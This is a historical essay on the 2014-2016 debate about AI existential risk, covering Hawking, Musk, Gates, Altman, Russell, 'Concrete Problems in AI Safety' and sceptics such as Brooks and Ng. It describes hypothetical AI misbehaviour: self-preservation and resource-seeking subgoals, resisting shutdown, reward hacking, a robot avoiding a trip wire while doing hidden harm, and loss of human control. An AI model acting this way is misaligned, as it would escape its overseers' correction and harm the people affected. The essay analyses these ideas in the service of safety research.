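In December 2014 the BBC asked Hawking, who had motor neurone disease and spoke through a computer, about his new system. It included software from the keyboard company SwiftKey that learned how he thought and suggested the word he might want next. He replied that the primitive AI of the day had been very useful, and then said that full AI "could spell the end of the human race". He began that sentence with "I think". The BBC's *Stephen Hawking warns artificial intelligence could end mankind* left those two words out, but the news agency AFP kept them in *Hawking warns AI could spell end of human race* (Space Daily, 2014).

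Hawking's one reason was that a full AI would redesign itself at an ever-increasing rate, and people, held back by slow biological evolution, could not compete. This repeats Good's argument and, like it, leaves out what goals the machine would have. It also overlooks how much more capable people have become over the past few centuries through science, schooling and tools, with almost no help from evolution.

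The BBC also asked Rollo Carpenter, creator of the chatbot Cleverbot, who mostly shared Hawking's premises but was more hopeful. He expected full AI within the next few decades, a more specific timeline than Hawking gave. He could not say whether a machine cleverer than people would help, ignore or destroy them, but he thought a good result was more likely and that people would stay in charge "for a decently long time".

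A Reddit user asked Gates how much of an existential threat machine superintelligence would be. In his reply, which Quartz's *Bill Gates joins Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking* printed in full, Gates said that machines would first do a lot of jobs without being superintelligent, which should be good if people managed it well. "A few decades after that", the intelligence would be strong enough to be a concern. He said he agreed with Musk and did not understand why some people were not concerned.

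Gates and Musk disagreed about when AI would become dangerous. In November Musk had expected serious danger by 2024 at the latest. Gates expected it only decades after machines had taken over jobs, which had not yet happened. Someone who accepted Gates's schedule would have wanted governments to think about employment first and leave superintelligence mostly to researchers. The two men did agree on the need for caution, which is how Engadget's *Bill Gates doesn't get why we're not worried about super intelligent AI* (2015) summed up Musk's stance. Hutt's *Bill Gates on Reddit* (2016) reported that Gates repeated his agreement with Musk and Hawking in another Reddit session early that year.

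In the 2015 session, Gates also predicted that within ten years computers would be very good at vision, speech and translation, and that robots would be able to pick fruit and move hospital patients, according to Design News (2015). He was right about the software, but the simple physical jobs turned out to be among the harder ones to automate. In 2025 people still did most of the fruit picking and patient lifting, while AI systems were writing programs and solving hard mathematical problems.

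Not everybody at Microsoft agreed with Gates. A few days earlier Horvitz, a senior figure at Microsoft Research who had commissioned the AAAI panel of 2008, had said that he "fundamentally" did not believe AI presented any great risks, according to The Week's *Bill Gates*.

### Altman's proposals

Altman was the least famous of the group in 2015. He ran Y Combinator, which invests in startups, and wrote the most thorough of these warnings. In *Machine intelligence, part 1* (Altman), he accepted that an engineered virus was a more certain threat than AI, but thought the virus was less likely to kill everyone. Like Bostrom, he thought a machine could kill people without hostility, much as people wash their hands without wishing the bacteria harm. He added that he had learned as a student in Stanford's AI laboratory that programs often achieve the goal they are given in ways nobody predicted.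 He was the only one of these public figures to repeat the part of Bostrom's argument about goals.

Altman declined to say when it would happen. Progress might look slow and then go "vertical", and since nobody understood how human intelligence works, researchers could be completely off track or "one algorithm away". For anyone who wanted to guess, he suggested starting from a brain with 100 trillion synapses, the connections between nerve cells, and neurons that fire about five times a second. That makes 500 trillion signals a second. If a computer can imitate each signal with one arithmetic operation, a generous assumption, the fastest supercomputer of 2015 was already more than 60 times as fast as needed. By his figures, researchers mostly lacked the algorithms, and nobody knew how to predict when those would be found.

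The second post came out in the first week of March, as Dataconomy's *Y Combinator's Sam Altman Jumps on AI Regulation Bandwagon* (2015) shows. In *Machine intelligence, part 2* (Altman), he asked all governments to regulate superhuman machine intelligence, and made several suggestions:

- A new agency would look for groups that were training such a system or already getting help from one, and companies would periodically show it what their systems could do.
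- Beyond some threshold, developers would work only on computers with no connection to any network. A person would have to approve each round of self-improvement, and outsiders would review parts of the code.
- The first superhuman system would have to follow built-in rules: cause no harm to humanity, detect other such systems without acting against them, and otherwise have no effect on the world.
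- Governments would fund groups that complied, especially for safety research, and would start thinking about how people could live alongside such machines in the long run.

Altman admitted that nobody knew how to implement the built-in rules, and he doubted that the safeguards would stop anything except accidents, because people would always be the weak link. He did not mention that a system forbidden to affect the world cannot cure a disease or earn money. Nobody would have a reason to build one, and a rival could gain by building a system that ignored the rules.

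Less than three months later, Altman was planning to build one himself. On 25 May 2015 he wrote to Musk that he had been "thinking a lot about whether it's possible to stop humanity from developing AI" and had concluded that it almost definitely was not. He thought it would therefore be good for someone other than Google to get there first, and he proposed a "Manhattan Project for AI". In June he suggested holding back a letter on regulation until the new laboratory had started, and Musk agreed. Altman had promised in May to support all regulation, so he still favoured having some. But he had written in March that good rules would slow down the bad guys and speed up the good guys, and by the summer he expected to be running a laboratory that he counted among the good guys.

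### Where the ideas came from

Musk and Altman both recommended *Superintelligence* in writing, and Altman called it the best thing he had seen on the topic. Gates recommended it in March 2015 at a business forum in China, where he appeared with Musk. The Christian Science Monitor's *Will the machines take over* noted that Musk also recommended Barrat's *Our Final Invention*.

The article in *The Independent* came from people close to the institutes. It cannot have come from Bostrom's book, because Oxford published that two months later. Tegmark was about to launch FLI's public work, and according to Moss (2014), he, Hawking and Russell all sat on CSER's advisory board. The authors were therefore asking for more of the kind of research their own organisations did, but the newspaper did not mention this in its note about them. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström (2014) doubted that Hawking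 had led the work. He guessed that Tegmark had initiated the article and written most of it, because an earlier text by Tegmark was so similar in content and style.

More links formed over the following year. Musk joined CSER's board in 2014. FLI's scientific advisory board came to include Hawking, Musk, Russell, Wilczek and Bostrom, along with the actor Morgan Freeman, who had appeared in *Transcendence*. Tallinn had helped fund all four institutes and had invested early in DeepMind. In January 2015 Musk became FLI's main donor. Altman thanked Muehlhauser, who ran MIRI, and Holden Karnofsky, whose organisation Open Philanthropy became one of the largest funders of AI safety, among others, for reading drafts of his posts. He thanked Dario Amodei most warmly. Amodei later worked for Altman at OpenAI, then left to co-found a competitor, Anthropic.

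The famous figures' warnings, like those of the four institutes, were not fully independent. There was nothing improper in this, since busy people normally learn about a technical subject from whoever has studied it. The famous figures added their judgement that the argument was good enough to repeat in public, and Musk and Altman were also willing to spend money and years on it.

### Kurzweil, Page and Schmidt

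The best-known optimists all worked at Google, which had more to gain from AI than almost any other company. That is a reason to check their arguments carefully, though it does not make them wrong.

The inventor Ray Kurzweil, then a director of engineering at Google, replied to Hawking within three weeks in *Don't Fear Artificial Intelligence*, published in Time on 19 December 2014. Although he expected human-level AI by 2029, far sooner than most researchers did, he pointed out that humanity had lived with existential risks since the nuclear drills of his childhood. He argued that AI was in the hands of a billion or more people with phones, rather than one villain or government as in films. If they all became more capable together, no single group could easily dominate the rest. He also cited biologists' safety guidelines as evidence that a profession can manage a dangerous technology. The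 guidelines grew out of a 1975 meeting at Asilomar and had held for 39 years without a serious accident.

The biology example is his best because it is a real success, but it involved controlling organisms that cannot plan. If Bostrom was right about the treacherous turn, 39 years without serious problems would be less reassuring for AI. The point about phones confuses using a system with controlling it. A billion people could search the web with Google's AI, but only Google could change it.

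Larry Page, Google's co-founder, held a more radical view, but most of what is known about it comes from people who argued with him. In 2026, Musk told the jury in his case against OpenAI that he had once asked Page what would happen if AI wiped out all humans. By Musk's account, Page said that would be fine so long as AI survived, and called him a "speciesist" for caring more about humans (quoted in Dawn's *Musk says OpenAI owes its takeoff to his connections*). Musk dated the quarrel to 2015 and called it the reason OpenAI exists (Roytburg, 2026, *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people*). He had an obvious interest in telling it that way, because he was accusing OpenAI of betraying its founding purpose. The jury sided with OpenAI, and Musk said he would appeal (KTVU, 2026, *Live updates*).

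Tegmark gave a version more sympathetic to Page in his book *Life 3.0*, nine years before the trial. He had heard Musk and Page argue at a party and also remembered the word "speciesist". In Tegmark's telling, Page thought that digital life was the natural next step in cosmic evolution. Page believed that life could spread through the galaxy only if it was digital, and that free digital minds would almost certainly turn out well. He worried that fear of AI would delay all this or hand the technology to the military. Tegmark's account therefore supports Musk's on the insult and on Page's general outlook, but not on the claim that Page would have been content with human extinction.

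Page's position includes a serious moral argument. If a digital mind could think and feel as a person does, it is hard to see why its happiness should count for less because it runs on silicon. But his optimism also assumes that the minds that spread through the galaxy would have feelings, or would care about anything worthwhile. That assumption could fail, because a paperclip maximiser, which values only paperclips, would also spread through the galaxy.

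Eric Schmidt, Google's chairman, told a conference in December 2014 that such fears were normal but "to some degree misguided", according to Business Insider's *Eric Schmidt Snarks At The Idea That Killer Robots Will Decimate Humanity* (2014). He said an AI takeover would have to happen while nobody was watching. *Google Executive Chairman Says Fears of AI Misguided* (mrengine, 2014) copies a passage from the news site CNET in which he also compared AI to the mechanical loom, which he said had caused "absolute dislocation" and left everyone better off. The loom is a fair precedent for lost jobs, which were the first stage in Gates's sequence. It has little bearing on loss of control, because a loom has no goals that could lead it to resist being switched off.

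Schmidt did not dismiss safety altogether. A year later he and his colleague Jared Cohen argued for a system that would let AI research proceed safely (World Economic Forum, 2015). But in March 2016, two weeks after his company's program beat Lee Sedol, he again said that people had little to fear and that computers running amok belonged in the movies (Roberts, 2016, *Google's Schmidt Says Computers Not a Threat to Humans or Jobs*). At a conference in Stockholm he pointed out that Musk was himself funding a laboratory to develop the kind of AI Schmidt was describing, according to Business Insider's *Eric Schmidt dismissed the AI fears raised by Stephen Hawking*. Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook took a similar view that spring, calling an AI catastrophe far-fetched and much less likely than disasters from disease or violence. By 2017 he and Musk were bickering about it in public (Lev-Ram, 2017,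 *Why Futurist Ray Kurzweil Isn't Worried About Technology Stealing Your Job*).

Schmidt later revised both parts of his view. In February 2017 he told a security conference that he had been "proven completely wrong" in his early doubts about what AI could do (Hackett, *Alphabet's Eric Schmidt*, 2017). In 2014 he had taken it for granted that somebody would be watching, but in December 2024 he said that once AI systems start to improve themselves, "we need to seriously think about unplugging it", and that somebody would have to be ready and able to do so (Confino, *Ex–Google CEO Eric Schmidt warns that when AI starts to self-improve*, 2024).

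## AI researchers who shared the concern

Sceptical journalists often pointed out that Hawking, Musk and Gates had never done AI research. Stuart Russell had been doing it since the 1980s, and more than a thousand universities taught from the textbook he wrote with Peter Norvig. He began speaking publicly about the risk in 2013, on a panel at one of the main AI conferences, a year before Bostrom's *Superintelligence* came out. He was interested in the subject before then, and a reader noted in the LessWrong discussion *AI value alignment problem / AI goal alignment problem* that the textbook's 2009 edition already explained the intelligence explosion and cited Yudkowsky.

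Russell signed the May 2014 article in *The Independent*, which did not explain why a machine would do harm. He gave an explanation six months later.

### Russell's argument

Russell's *Of myths and moonshine* (2014) replied to the same Edge.org conversation that MIRI answered. In a passage that FHI reprinted, he wrote that the concern was "simply the ability to make high-quality decisions", not that machines would become conscious or evil. Quality here depends on an objective that some person has specified. If a system controls many variables and its objective depends on only some of them, it "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values", and those variables may include things that people care about.

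An example with two variables shows why. Suppose a town has 100 units of water a day to divide between its fields and its river, and the harvest in tonnes is ten times the square root of the number of units that reach the fields. A system whose only objective is to maximise the harvest sends all 100 units to the fields. The town gets 100 tonnes and the river runs dry. Leaving 19 units in the river would have reduced the harvest by only 10 tonnes, and the last unit adds just half a tonne. But water left in the river has no value under the objective, so the system will use another unit for any gain in the harvest, however small.

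Russell's "often" is an important qualification, because the system has no reason to change something that does not affect the harvest, such as the colour of the pump house. *Dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation* adds that Russell's claim is less obvious when the variables need only reach plausible values. If the town asks for 90 tonnes, the system can stop at 81 units. But if the town also wants the harvest to vary as little as possible, the system again has something to minimise, and so has a reason to hold the river back in a reservoir in case of drought.

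Designers could protect the river by adding it to the objective, but they would also have to think of everything else that matters, and Russell thought human values were at best very difficult to define.

This argument requires fewer assumptions than Bostrom's, because it applies to a system of modest intelligence and doesn't depend on an intelligence explosion. It also proves less, since a river running dry would not end humanity. To argue that such a system could threaten humanity as a whole, Russell relied on two of the subgoals that Omohundro and Bostrom had described, self-preservation and acquiring resources. He added that a system connected to the internet could do irreversible damage.

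### The comparison with nuclear physics

The "moonshine" in Russell's title comes from Ernest Rutherford, the leading authority on the atomic nucleus, who said on 11 September 1933 that anyone hoping to get power from atoms was talking moonshine. The next day the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Russell used the story to argue against people who were sure that AI would pose no danger for centuries.

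The Rutherford story is a good answer to that kind of certainty. If Rutherford could be so wrong about his own subject, an AI professor's confident statement does not settle much. But the story isn't evidence of how likely human-level AI was. People remember Rutherford's remark because it turned out to be wrong, and have forgotten most of the confident dismissals that turned out to be right.

Szilard also had only an idea. He knew of no element that would sustain the reaction, and physicists did not discover uranium fission until more than five years later. The atom bombs fell on Hiroshima and Nagasaki twelve years after his insight, as the NZ Herald noted in an article on Russell's views. This history fits a sudden breakthrough followed by years of engineering better than an overnight catastrophe, but that is not very reassuring if MIRI was right that the safety work would take decades.

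Russell also compared AI with nuclear fusion. Fusion researchers treat containment as part of their job, and he thought AI researchers should treat value alignment the same way. But a fusion reactor produces nothing unless it contains the hot fuel, whereas a company can sell a capable AI system long before anyone has aligned it properly. Russell expected the market to help. In Scientific American's *Should We Fear Supersmart Robots?* (2016), he wrote that if one domestic robot cooked the family cat for dinner, the whole industry would be out of business. He was probably right about a harm that obvious, but customers are less likely to notice one that is slow or that falls on somebody else.

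### A machine that learns what people want

Russell proposed a remedy in the same article. He wrote that a machine's only purpose should be to realise human values, and that it should start out uncertain what those values are and learn about them from people's choices. He argued that such a machine would let people switch it off, because they would presumably do so only to prevent a mistake. Later that year, he and the political scientist Allan Dafoe also published a reply to Etzioni.

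The technical version builds on reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to earn as much of a numerical reward as it can. In inverse reinforcement learning, the program instead watches a person act and infers what reward that person is pursuing. In *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016), Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, including Russell, pointed out two problems with simply letting a robot watch people. A robot that copied a person's values would learn to seek coffee for itself, when it should be trying to get coffee for the person. And someone who makes coffee as efficiently as possible teaches the robot less than someone who stops to show it where the spare coffee is.

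"Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning" proposes a game for two players, a human and a robot. Both receive the same reward, but only the human knows what determines it. The robot therefore has a reason to learn this from the human, and the human has a reason to teach it, even though neither behavior is programmed in.

They illustrated this with paperclips and staples, presumably a nod to Bostrom. The human values each paperclip at θ and each staple at 1 − θ, with θ between 0 and 1. At first the robot considers every value of θ equally likely. The human first makes either two items of one kind or one of each. Then the robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each.

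Suppose θ is 0.49, so that the human likes staples slightly better. Someone who ignored the robot would make two staples, worth 1.02. The robot would conclude that θ was below 0.5, act on the average of 0.25, and make 90 staples, worth 45.9. If the human makes one of each instead, they are worth 1.00, but the robot infers that the human likes both about equally and makes 50 of each, worth 50. The human loses 0.02 on their own items and gains 4.1 on the robot's. In the best solution, the human makes one of each whenever θ is between about 0.45 and 0.55.

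Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also ran a simulation in which a demonstrator steered a robot around a map, and the robot then had to find good places on its own from a random starting point. They tried 500 random sets of preferences. The robot did better after watching a demonstrator who visited several good areas than after watching one who went straight to the best spot and stayed there. It also learned best when it expected the demonstrator to make some mistakes. But the demonstrator was also a program, so the experiment didn't measure how well real people would teach.

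A bigger limitation is that the mathematics finds the best pair of strategies as though somebody could program both the robot and the human, which the paper calls clearly infeasible. The calculation also required far more computation as the number of possible preferences grew. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) reduced the computation exponentially and relaxed the assumption that the human acts rationally.

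Russell acknowledged that people are irrational and weak-willed, that they disagree with each other, and that a machine should not learn from the evil ones. He still expected machines to learn enough about human values, partly from the enormous amount that people have written and filmed. He has since proved largely right, as language models can describe in great detail what people care about. Making a system act on this knowledge has been harder. The rules of the 2016 game require the robot to serve the human, but nobody has found a way to write such a rule into a neural network, which gets its behaviour from training.

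### Dietterich and Horvitz

Horvitz and Thomas Dietterich of Oregon State University, the AAAI's president in 2015, took a position between Russell's and the sceptics'. They set it out in January 2015 in *Benefits and Risks of Artificial Intelligence* (Dietterich and Horvitz, 2015) and at greater length that October in *Rise of Concerns About AI*.

They thought computer scientists should concentrate on five nearer risks. AI software has bugs, and criminals can attack it. Machines may carry out orders too literally, as when a self-driving car told to reach the airport as quickly as possible drives at 125 miles an hour. People may have to take over from a machine without knowing what it was doing, which has contributed to airline accidents. Automation may also widen the gap between rich and poor.

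Dietterich and Horvitz called the car that followed its instructions too literally an example of the "Sorcerer's Apprentice" problem, after a story that Russell had also used. They thought many of the scenarios about superintelligence were variations on it. They agreed with Russell about how a machine could go wrong, but were much less convinced that one would become powerful enough to threaten humanity. They wrote that an intelligence explosion ran counter to what computer scientists understood about the limits that complexity places on learning and reasoning. They allowed that machines might improve themselves in significant jumps, and wanted researchers to study any way people could lose control, even if the risk was small and distant. They pointed out that a system that controlled weapons or financial markets could be dangerous without being particularly intelligent.

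The headlines left out the call for research. The January article got attention from the BBC and others for playing down existential risk, according to a LessWrong post now titled *(misleading title removed)*.

In *How To Create an Intelligence Explosion*, Dietterich (2015) objected to nuclear metaphors, writing that people talked as if researchers were handling a substance called "Smartonium" that would explode if they put enough of it in one place. He thought an explosion would require a system that could run experiments, discover shortcuts for hard computations, design new computing devices, and give those devices the autonomy and resources to do the same. He considered only the last of these dangerous, and knew of no system that had done it.

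Dietterich's remedy was to limit the resources that new devices receive, which he called easy because engineers do it every day when they test things. But tests end, and a company that makes money from a system has a reason to give it more autonomy afterwards. His argument makes an accidental intelligence explosion look unlikely, though it is less reassuring about one that somebody causes deliberately in the hope of gaining an advantage.

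### Scott Alexander's list

By the spring of 2015, many articles claimed that celebrities feared AI while the people who built it did not. Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who wrote the blog Slate Star Codex, responded in May with *AI Researchers On AI Risk*. He complained that journalists kept quoting the same few sceptics, such as Ng and LeCun, and listed researchers who disagreed with them. He included only prominent professors and industry scientists who worked on AI and had made several strong statements about extreme risk or a near-term "singularity", in which machines design ever smarter machines. People from MIRI and FLI helped him.

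The list has twelve names, including Turing and Good, who had both died by then. Richard Sutton, co-author of the most widely used textbook on reinforcement learning, had said that human-level AIs "will not be under our control". David McAllester, whose work influenced the chess computer Deep Blue, thought that self-improving machines were inevitable and called the scenario "incredibly dangerous". Shane Legg of DeepMind had forecast an AI boom around 2020 and human-level AI in the mid-2020s, though he expected that many people would not accept that it had arrived. The boom came roughly when he predicted, and people still disagree about whether AI has reached human level.

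Alexander's list refutes the claim that no real AI researcher was worried. It doesn't show how many were, because he chose people for their opinions, and someone else could have made a long list of sceptics the same way. His criteria also admitted people who disagreed with each other. The roboticist Hans Moravec expected machines to surpass humans by 2050 and welcomed it. Jürgen Schmidhuber, a pioneer of neural networks, had said only that Russell's concerns seemed reasonable, then described how superintelligent machines with different goals would compete. Alexander included Murray Shanahan of Imperial College London on the basis of a publisher's description of a forthcoming book.

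One reader objected that people who believe in superintelligence are more likely to go into AI, much as people who hope for life on Mars may go into astronomy. Alexander replied that if critics dismissed AI researchers as biased and everyone else as ignorant, there would be nobody left to trust. Another reader answered that both groups might be untrustworthy, for different reasons. That is possible, but it would be a reason to examine the arguments directly, and it would apply equally to the sceptical researchers.

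Alexander also thought the two sides hardly disagreed, though he acknowledged serious differences over how urgent the work was. Both wanted a few bright people to start working on the problem, and neither wanted to panic or ban research. Even LeCun had said people should think about an AI uprising and plan precautions, however unlikely and distant it was. Alexander fairly described what people were saying in public in 2015, but the agreement was possible partly because nobody was asking for much. Ten years later, Yudkowsky and Soares were calling for a worldwide halt to the development of superintelligence.

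### "Concrete Problems in AI Safety"

In June 2016, six researchers published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016), a paper about accidents, which they defined as unintended and harmful behaviour resulting from the poor design of AI systems. Three of them worked at Google Brain, Google's deep learning group, and the others at OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley. They wrote that people could discuss accidents without invoking superintelligence, and that invoking it could make the discussion speculative and imprecise. They described five problems and illustrated each with an imaginary cleaning robot.

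| Problem | What the robot might do | A possible remedy | Why it may fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative side effects | Knock over a vase because that is faster than going around it | Penalise changes to the surroundings | The robot may stop other people from changing anything |
| Reward hacking | Close its eyes, if it earns a reward for seeing no mess | Leave a tempting loophole as a trip wire, and stop the robot if it uses it | A capable system may recognise the trap |
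| Scalable oversight | Throw out a stray phone with the sweet wrappers, because nobody can check every item | Learn from a few careful inspections which quick checks are reliable | A floor with no visible dirt may have a mess under the rug |
| Safe exploration | Try out a new way of mopping and put the wet mop in an electrical socket | Practise in a simulation | Simulations leave things out |
| Distributional shift | Use harsh factory cleaners in an office, or wash the office pets with soap | Train in many different places | The next place may be unlike all of them |

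The vase example illustrates the same problem as Russell's river example, on a smaller scale. Amodei and colleagues showed how hard it is to protect everything that an objective leaves out. Penalising every change from the starting state makes the robot resist changes that other people make. Comparing the outcome with what would have happened if the robot had done nothing avoids this, but "doing nothing" is hard to define for a robot that is carrying a heavy box. Another idea was to penalise the robot for having influence over its surroundings. A standard mathematical measure of influence counts the distinct outcomes an agent can reliably choose between, so a button that cuts the power to a million homes counts as very little influence. A robot with that penalty might also smash the vase immediately to remove its option of breaking it later.

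"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" listed cooperative inverse reinforcement learning as another approach to avoiding side effects, but said practical systems that could use it this way were a long way off. One of the paper's suggestions for scalable oversight was to train a model to predict how people would judge a system's behaviour. AI companies later made this a standard part of training chatbots.

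"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" includes Bostrom's ideas in less alarming language. It describes a system that recognises a trip wire and avoids it while doing less obvious harm elsewhere, which is a small version of his treacherous turn. The acknowledgements name mainstream AI researchers, including Ilya Sutskever and Google's Jeff Dean, alongside people from organisations concerned with existential risk, including Toby Ord of FHI and Jessica Taylor of MIRI. A grant from FLI supported Paul Christiano, one of the six people who wrote the paper.

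*Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) calls *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) a landmark, and *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) still uses its cleaning robot to explain the same problems. The paper succeeded where Russell had struggled partly because it came from Google Brain, which nobody could dismiss as outdated. A researcher who entered the field in those years recalled in 2026 that colleagues had written Russell off as a representative of "good old-fashioned AI", the approaches that machine learning had replaced. The paper also proposed experiments that a graduate student could start right away, such as testing whether a program could learn to move a block across a room without breaking any vases, when the set of vases changed each time.

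The same researcher remembered that conversations at conferences changed. Before 2016, some people had been openly hostile. Afterwards, strangers who heard that the researcher worked on stopping AI from killing everyone would say that this was cool, and then mention that they worked on computer vision. Most had not thought much about whether AI really might kill everyone. The researcher felt like a cult member whom others were too polite to argue with. This is one person's memory, but it fits the paper, which had offered readers interesting engineering problems that they could work on without believing that anyone's life depended on them.

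## AI researchers who thought the concern premature

The roboticist Rodney Brooks thought that worrying about deliberately evil AI was "an immense waste of time". He had directed MIT's computer science and AI laboratory and founded iRobot, which made the Roomba vacuum cleaner. By 2014 he was running another robot maker, Rethink Robotics. On 11 November 2014, less than three weeks after Musk's remark about summoning the demon, he published *Artificial intelligence is a tool, not a threat* (Robohub, 2014), in which he advised readers to relax. It was one of the fullest replies to the warnings by a prominent AI researcher.

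### What Brooks thought machines lacked

Brooks agreed that deep learning had made real progress, but thought people had misread what kind. A network could learn to tell whether a picture showed a cat, or whether a rise in temperature meant that a jet engine part was about to fail. But it did not know what a cat is, or that cats are more like dogs than like salamanders. It could not explain its answer or work out what would follow if the answer were false, and it did not want anything. Brooks thought an evil machine would need everything the network lacked, as well as an understanding of human motives, and that faster chips alone would not provide it.

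Rodney Brooks used the Roomba as his example because he considered it perhaps the most purposeful robot in the world. It came out on schedule, found its way around moved furniture, avoided stairs, and circled over a patch of floor for as long as its sensors detected dirt. Yet it did not know that people exist or that it was cleaning someone's house. It treated a person like any other obstacle, which even a sheep does not do. Baxter, Rethink's factory robot, stopped when it bumped into someone, but it did not connect the person in its way with the person who had trained it.

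Brooks wrote that nobody was really trying to give a robot the general knowledge of a system like IBM's Watson, because the difficulties were enormous and the benefits unclear. Researchers had known for decades about the symbol grounding problem, which is how to connect a program's words and symbols to the things they stand for. Doug Lenat's Cyc project had collected millions of carefully written logical sentences about everyday life, and Pushpinder Singh at MIT had gathered more from volunteers on the web. Other researchers found both collections useful, but neither had led to a system with even a simple understanding of the world.

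Brooks used flight to show how slow such progress is. People had been flying winged aircraft for more than a century but had only just got one to land on a branch, as birds do all the time. Extra computing power had helped a little, but the advance came mostly from working out the mathematics of stalling. Brooks thought that to succeed at being evil, a machine would need a direct understanding of the world, hands or tools more dexterous than ours, and enough insight into people to outwit them, and that each of these was much harder than landing on a branch. He therefore saw no reason to worry about evil AI in "the next few hundred years", and wrote that with spectacular luck AI would have the intentionality of a lizard within 30 years.

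*Mistaking Performance For Competence Misleads Estimates Of AI's 21st Century Promise* (Brooks, 2015) explained why intelligent people kept overestimating AI systems. Someone who can label a photograph "a baby with a stuffed toy" can also point to the baby, pick it up and change its nappy. We are used to these abilities going together, so when a program produces the same label, we assume it has the others too. Brooks said that it had none of them, and that a collage of baby parts might fool it. Similarly, chess programs could beat anyone alive but couldn't explain why a move was good.

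The distinction between performance and competence is the best thing in either essay. The 2014 essay only partly answers Bostrom and Russell, because neither of them thought a machine had to be evil to be dangerous. Brooks's argument still applies to them in one respect, since a machine that does not know people exist could hardly outwit them all, whatever its goals.

### Overpopulation on Mars

Andrew Ng, chief scientist of the Chinese search company Baidu, told the website Fusion that he did not work on stopping AI from turning evil for the same reason that he did not work on overpopulation on Mars. He had previously taught AI at Stanford and built AI systems at Google. The interview survives as *The case against killer robots* (Splinter) and is the earliest known source of the comparison. It had appeared by 27 February 2015, when Siegel (2015) posted a link under the same title.

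Ng allowed that AI might turn evil in hundreds or thousands of years, but said he did not know how to work on that productively now. He also pointed out that programs translating between English and Chinese had been trained on nearly every text that existed in both languages, yet were still much worse than human translators who had read a small fraction of those texts. He concluded that people learn by a very different algorithm, and that human-level AI was distant because it would need ideas nobody had yet.

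He kept using the comparison for years. Higginbotham heard it at a conference in San Francisco on 9 March 2016, the day AlphaGo first beat Lee Sedol (*The Google of China Says Robots Will Take Your Job*, 2016).

### LeCun, Bengio and Hinton

Journalists often grouped Yann LeCun, Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, pioneers of deep learning, with Ng. All three signed FLI's January 2015 letter calling for safety research, as did Oren Etzioni, according to *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"* (2015). They had different reasons for not being alarmed.

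In February 2014 LeCun told Piatetsky (2014), in *Part 2 of the Interview with Yann LeCun*, that it was "clearly a matter of time" before machines became intelligent, but hype annoyed him. In a 2015 interview excerpted in *Brains, real and metaphorical*, he said that his least favourite description of deep learning was that it works just like the brain. Researchers had promised too much before, which led to several "AI winters", periods when funding and interest collapsed. He also pointed out that an S-shaped curve looks exponential at first and then flattens.

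In Popular Science's *Bill Gates Fears A.I., But A.I. Researchers Know Better* (2015), he called Musk's comparison of AI with nuclear weapons exaggerated but also misinterpreted. He added that intelligence and autonomy are different things, an argument he later relied on heavily. The magazine also checked Musk's claim that the leading AI companies had taken great steps to ensure safety. It found that Vicarious, which Musk had invested in, was doing nothing about superintelligence.

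In January 2016 Bengio told Knight (2016), in *Will Machines Eliminate Us?*, that some people were "grossly overestimating" recent progress. He said machines did improve themselves, but very slowly, at narrow tasks, and only by working through millions of examples. They could not yet learn much from unlabelled data, which is how people and animals mostly learn. They also could not understand language, which he proposed to test by having a machine read a paragraph and answer any question about it as reasonably as a person would. He was more worried about military uses, manipulative advertising and unemployment than about a takeover. But he answered "Absolutely" when Knight asked whether it was still important to think about the eventual consequences.

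Hinton's view was the oddest of the three, because he did not expect AI to arrive before 2070 but still thought the situation hopeless, as political systems would use AI to terrorise people. He said this in a conversation with Bostrom after a meeting at the Royal Society in London, which Khatchadourian (2015) describes in *The Doomsday Invention*, a New Yorker profile of Bostrom. When Bostrom asked why he did the research at all, Hinton admitted that "the prospect of discovery is too sweet". Khatchadourian asked whether people could control such a machine. Hinton compared this to a child controlling its parents, and said that less intelligent things do not have a good record of controlling more intelligent ones.

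In 2015 Hinton more or less accepted Bostrom's fear about control, and his only reassurance was that the danger was far off. He told the BBVA Foundation in *Geoffrey Hinton* (2017) that machines would probably become smarter than people at almost everything, but he still thought it would take a long time.

### The Stanford panel

The One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100), a Stanford project that grew out of Horvitz's 2008 panel, published the closest thing to an official verdict in September 2016. Peter Stone of the University of Texas at Austin chaired the group of 17 that wrote the report. Thirteen worked at universities, most as computer scientists, though they included economist Erik Brynjolfsson and law professor Ryan Calo. The other four were Brooks, Etzioni, Ece Kamar of Microsoft Research and Astro Teller of X, a research laboratory that began inside Google. The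 group did not include Russell or anyone from the four institutes, so the report is little evidence of what Brooks's opponents would have conceded.

*Artificial Intelligence and Life in 2030* (One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence, 2016) found "no cause for concern that AI is an imminent threat to humankind". Nobody had built a machine with lasting goals and intentions of its own, and the report considered it unlikely that anyone would soon.

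The panel's finding concerned only an "imminent" threat. The panel was considering life in a typical North American city up to 2030, and it left out military uses. Its finding contradicts Musk, who had predicted serious danger within ten years, but not Bostrom, who had also denied that a breakthrough was near. Elsewhere the panel went much further and wrote that a race of superhuman robots was probably not even possible, a view LeCun and Hinton would not have shared.

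The panel also made predictions about ordinary technology, and by 2026 one of them looked too optimistic and another too pessimistic. It expected self-driving cars to be commonplace soon, and traffic jams and parking problems to become obsolete within 15 years. Driverless taxis now carry passengers in a number of cities, but those cities still have traffic jams. The panel also wrote that every AI application needs years of specialised research and its own unique construction. A single language model can now translate, write software and answer questions about tax law, although nobody built it specially for any of these tasks.

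AI100's third panel reported in November 2026 in a very different tone. It concluded that risks people once saw as pure science fiction were now emerging, and that even five years earlier few people had predicted where AI would be, according to Smith (2026), in *AI100 longitudinal study examines how AI has entered the mainstream*.

### The claim that human-level AI is far off

Sceptics tended to conflate three claims: that human-level AI was a long way off, that nobody could do anything useful about it yet, and that the fear was harming the field. A person could accept any one of these and reject the other two.

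Edward Feigenbaum, a Stanford pioneer of the field, told Khatchadourian that AI was "eons away". Etzioni, who also surveyed other researchers on the question, was more careful. He said that no responsible person expected anything like it in five or ten years, but that most computer scientists saw no reason it should not happen in a million years. He said he wanted evidence about the rate of progress.

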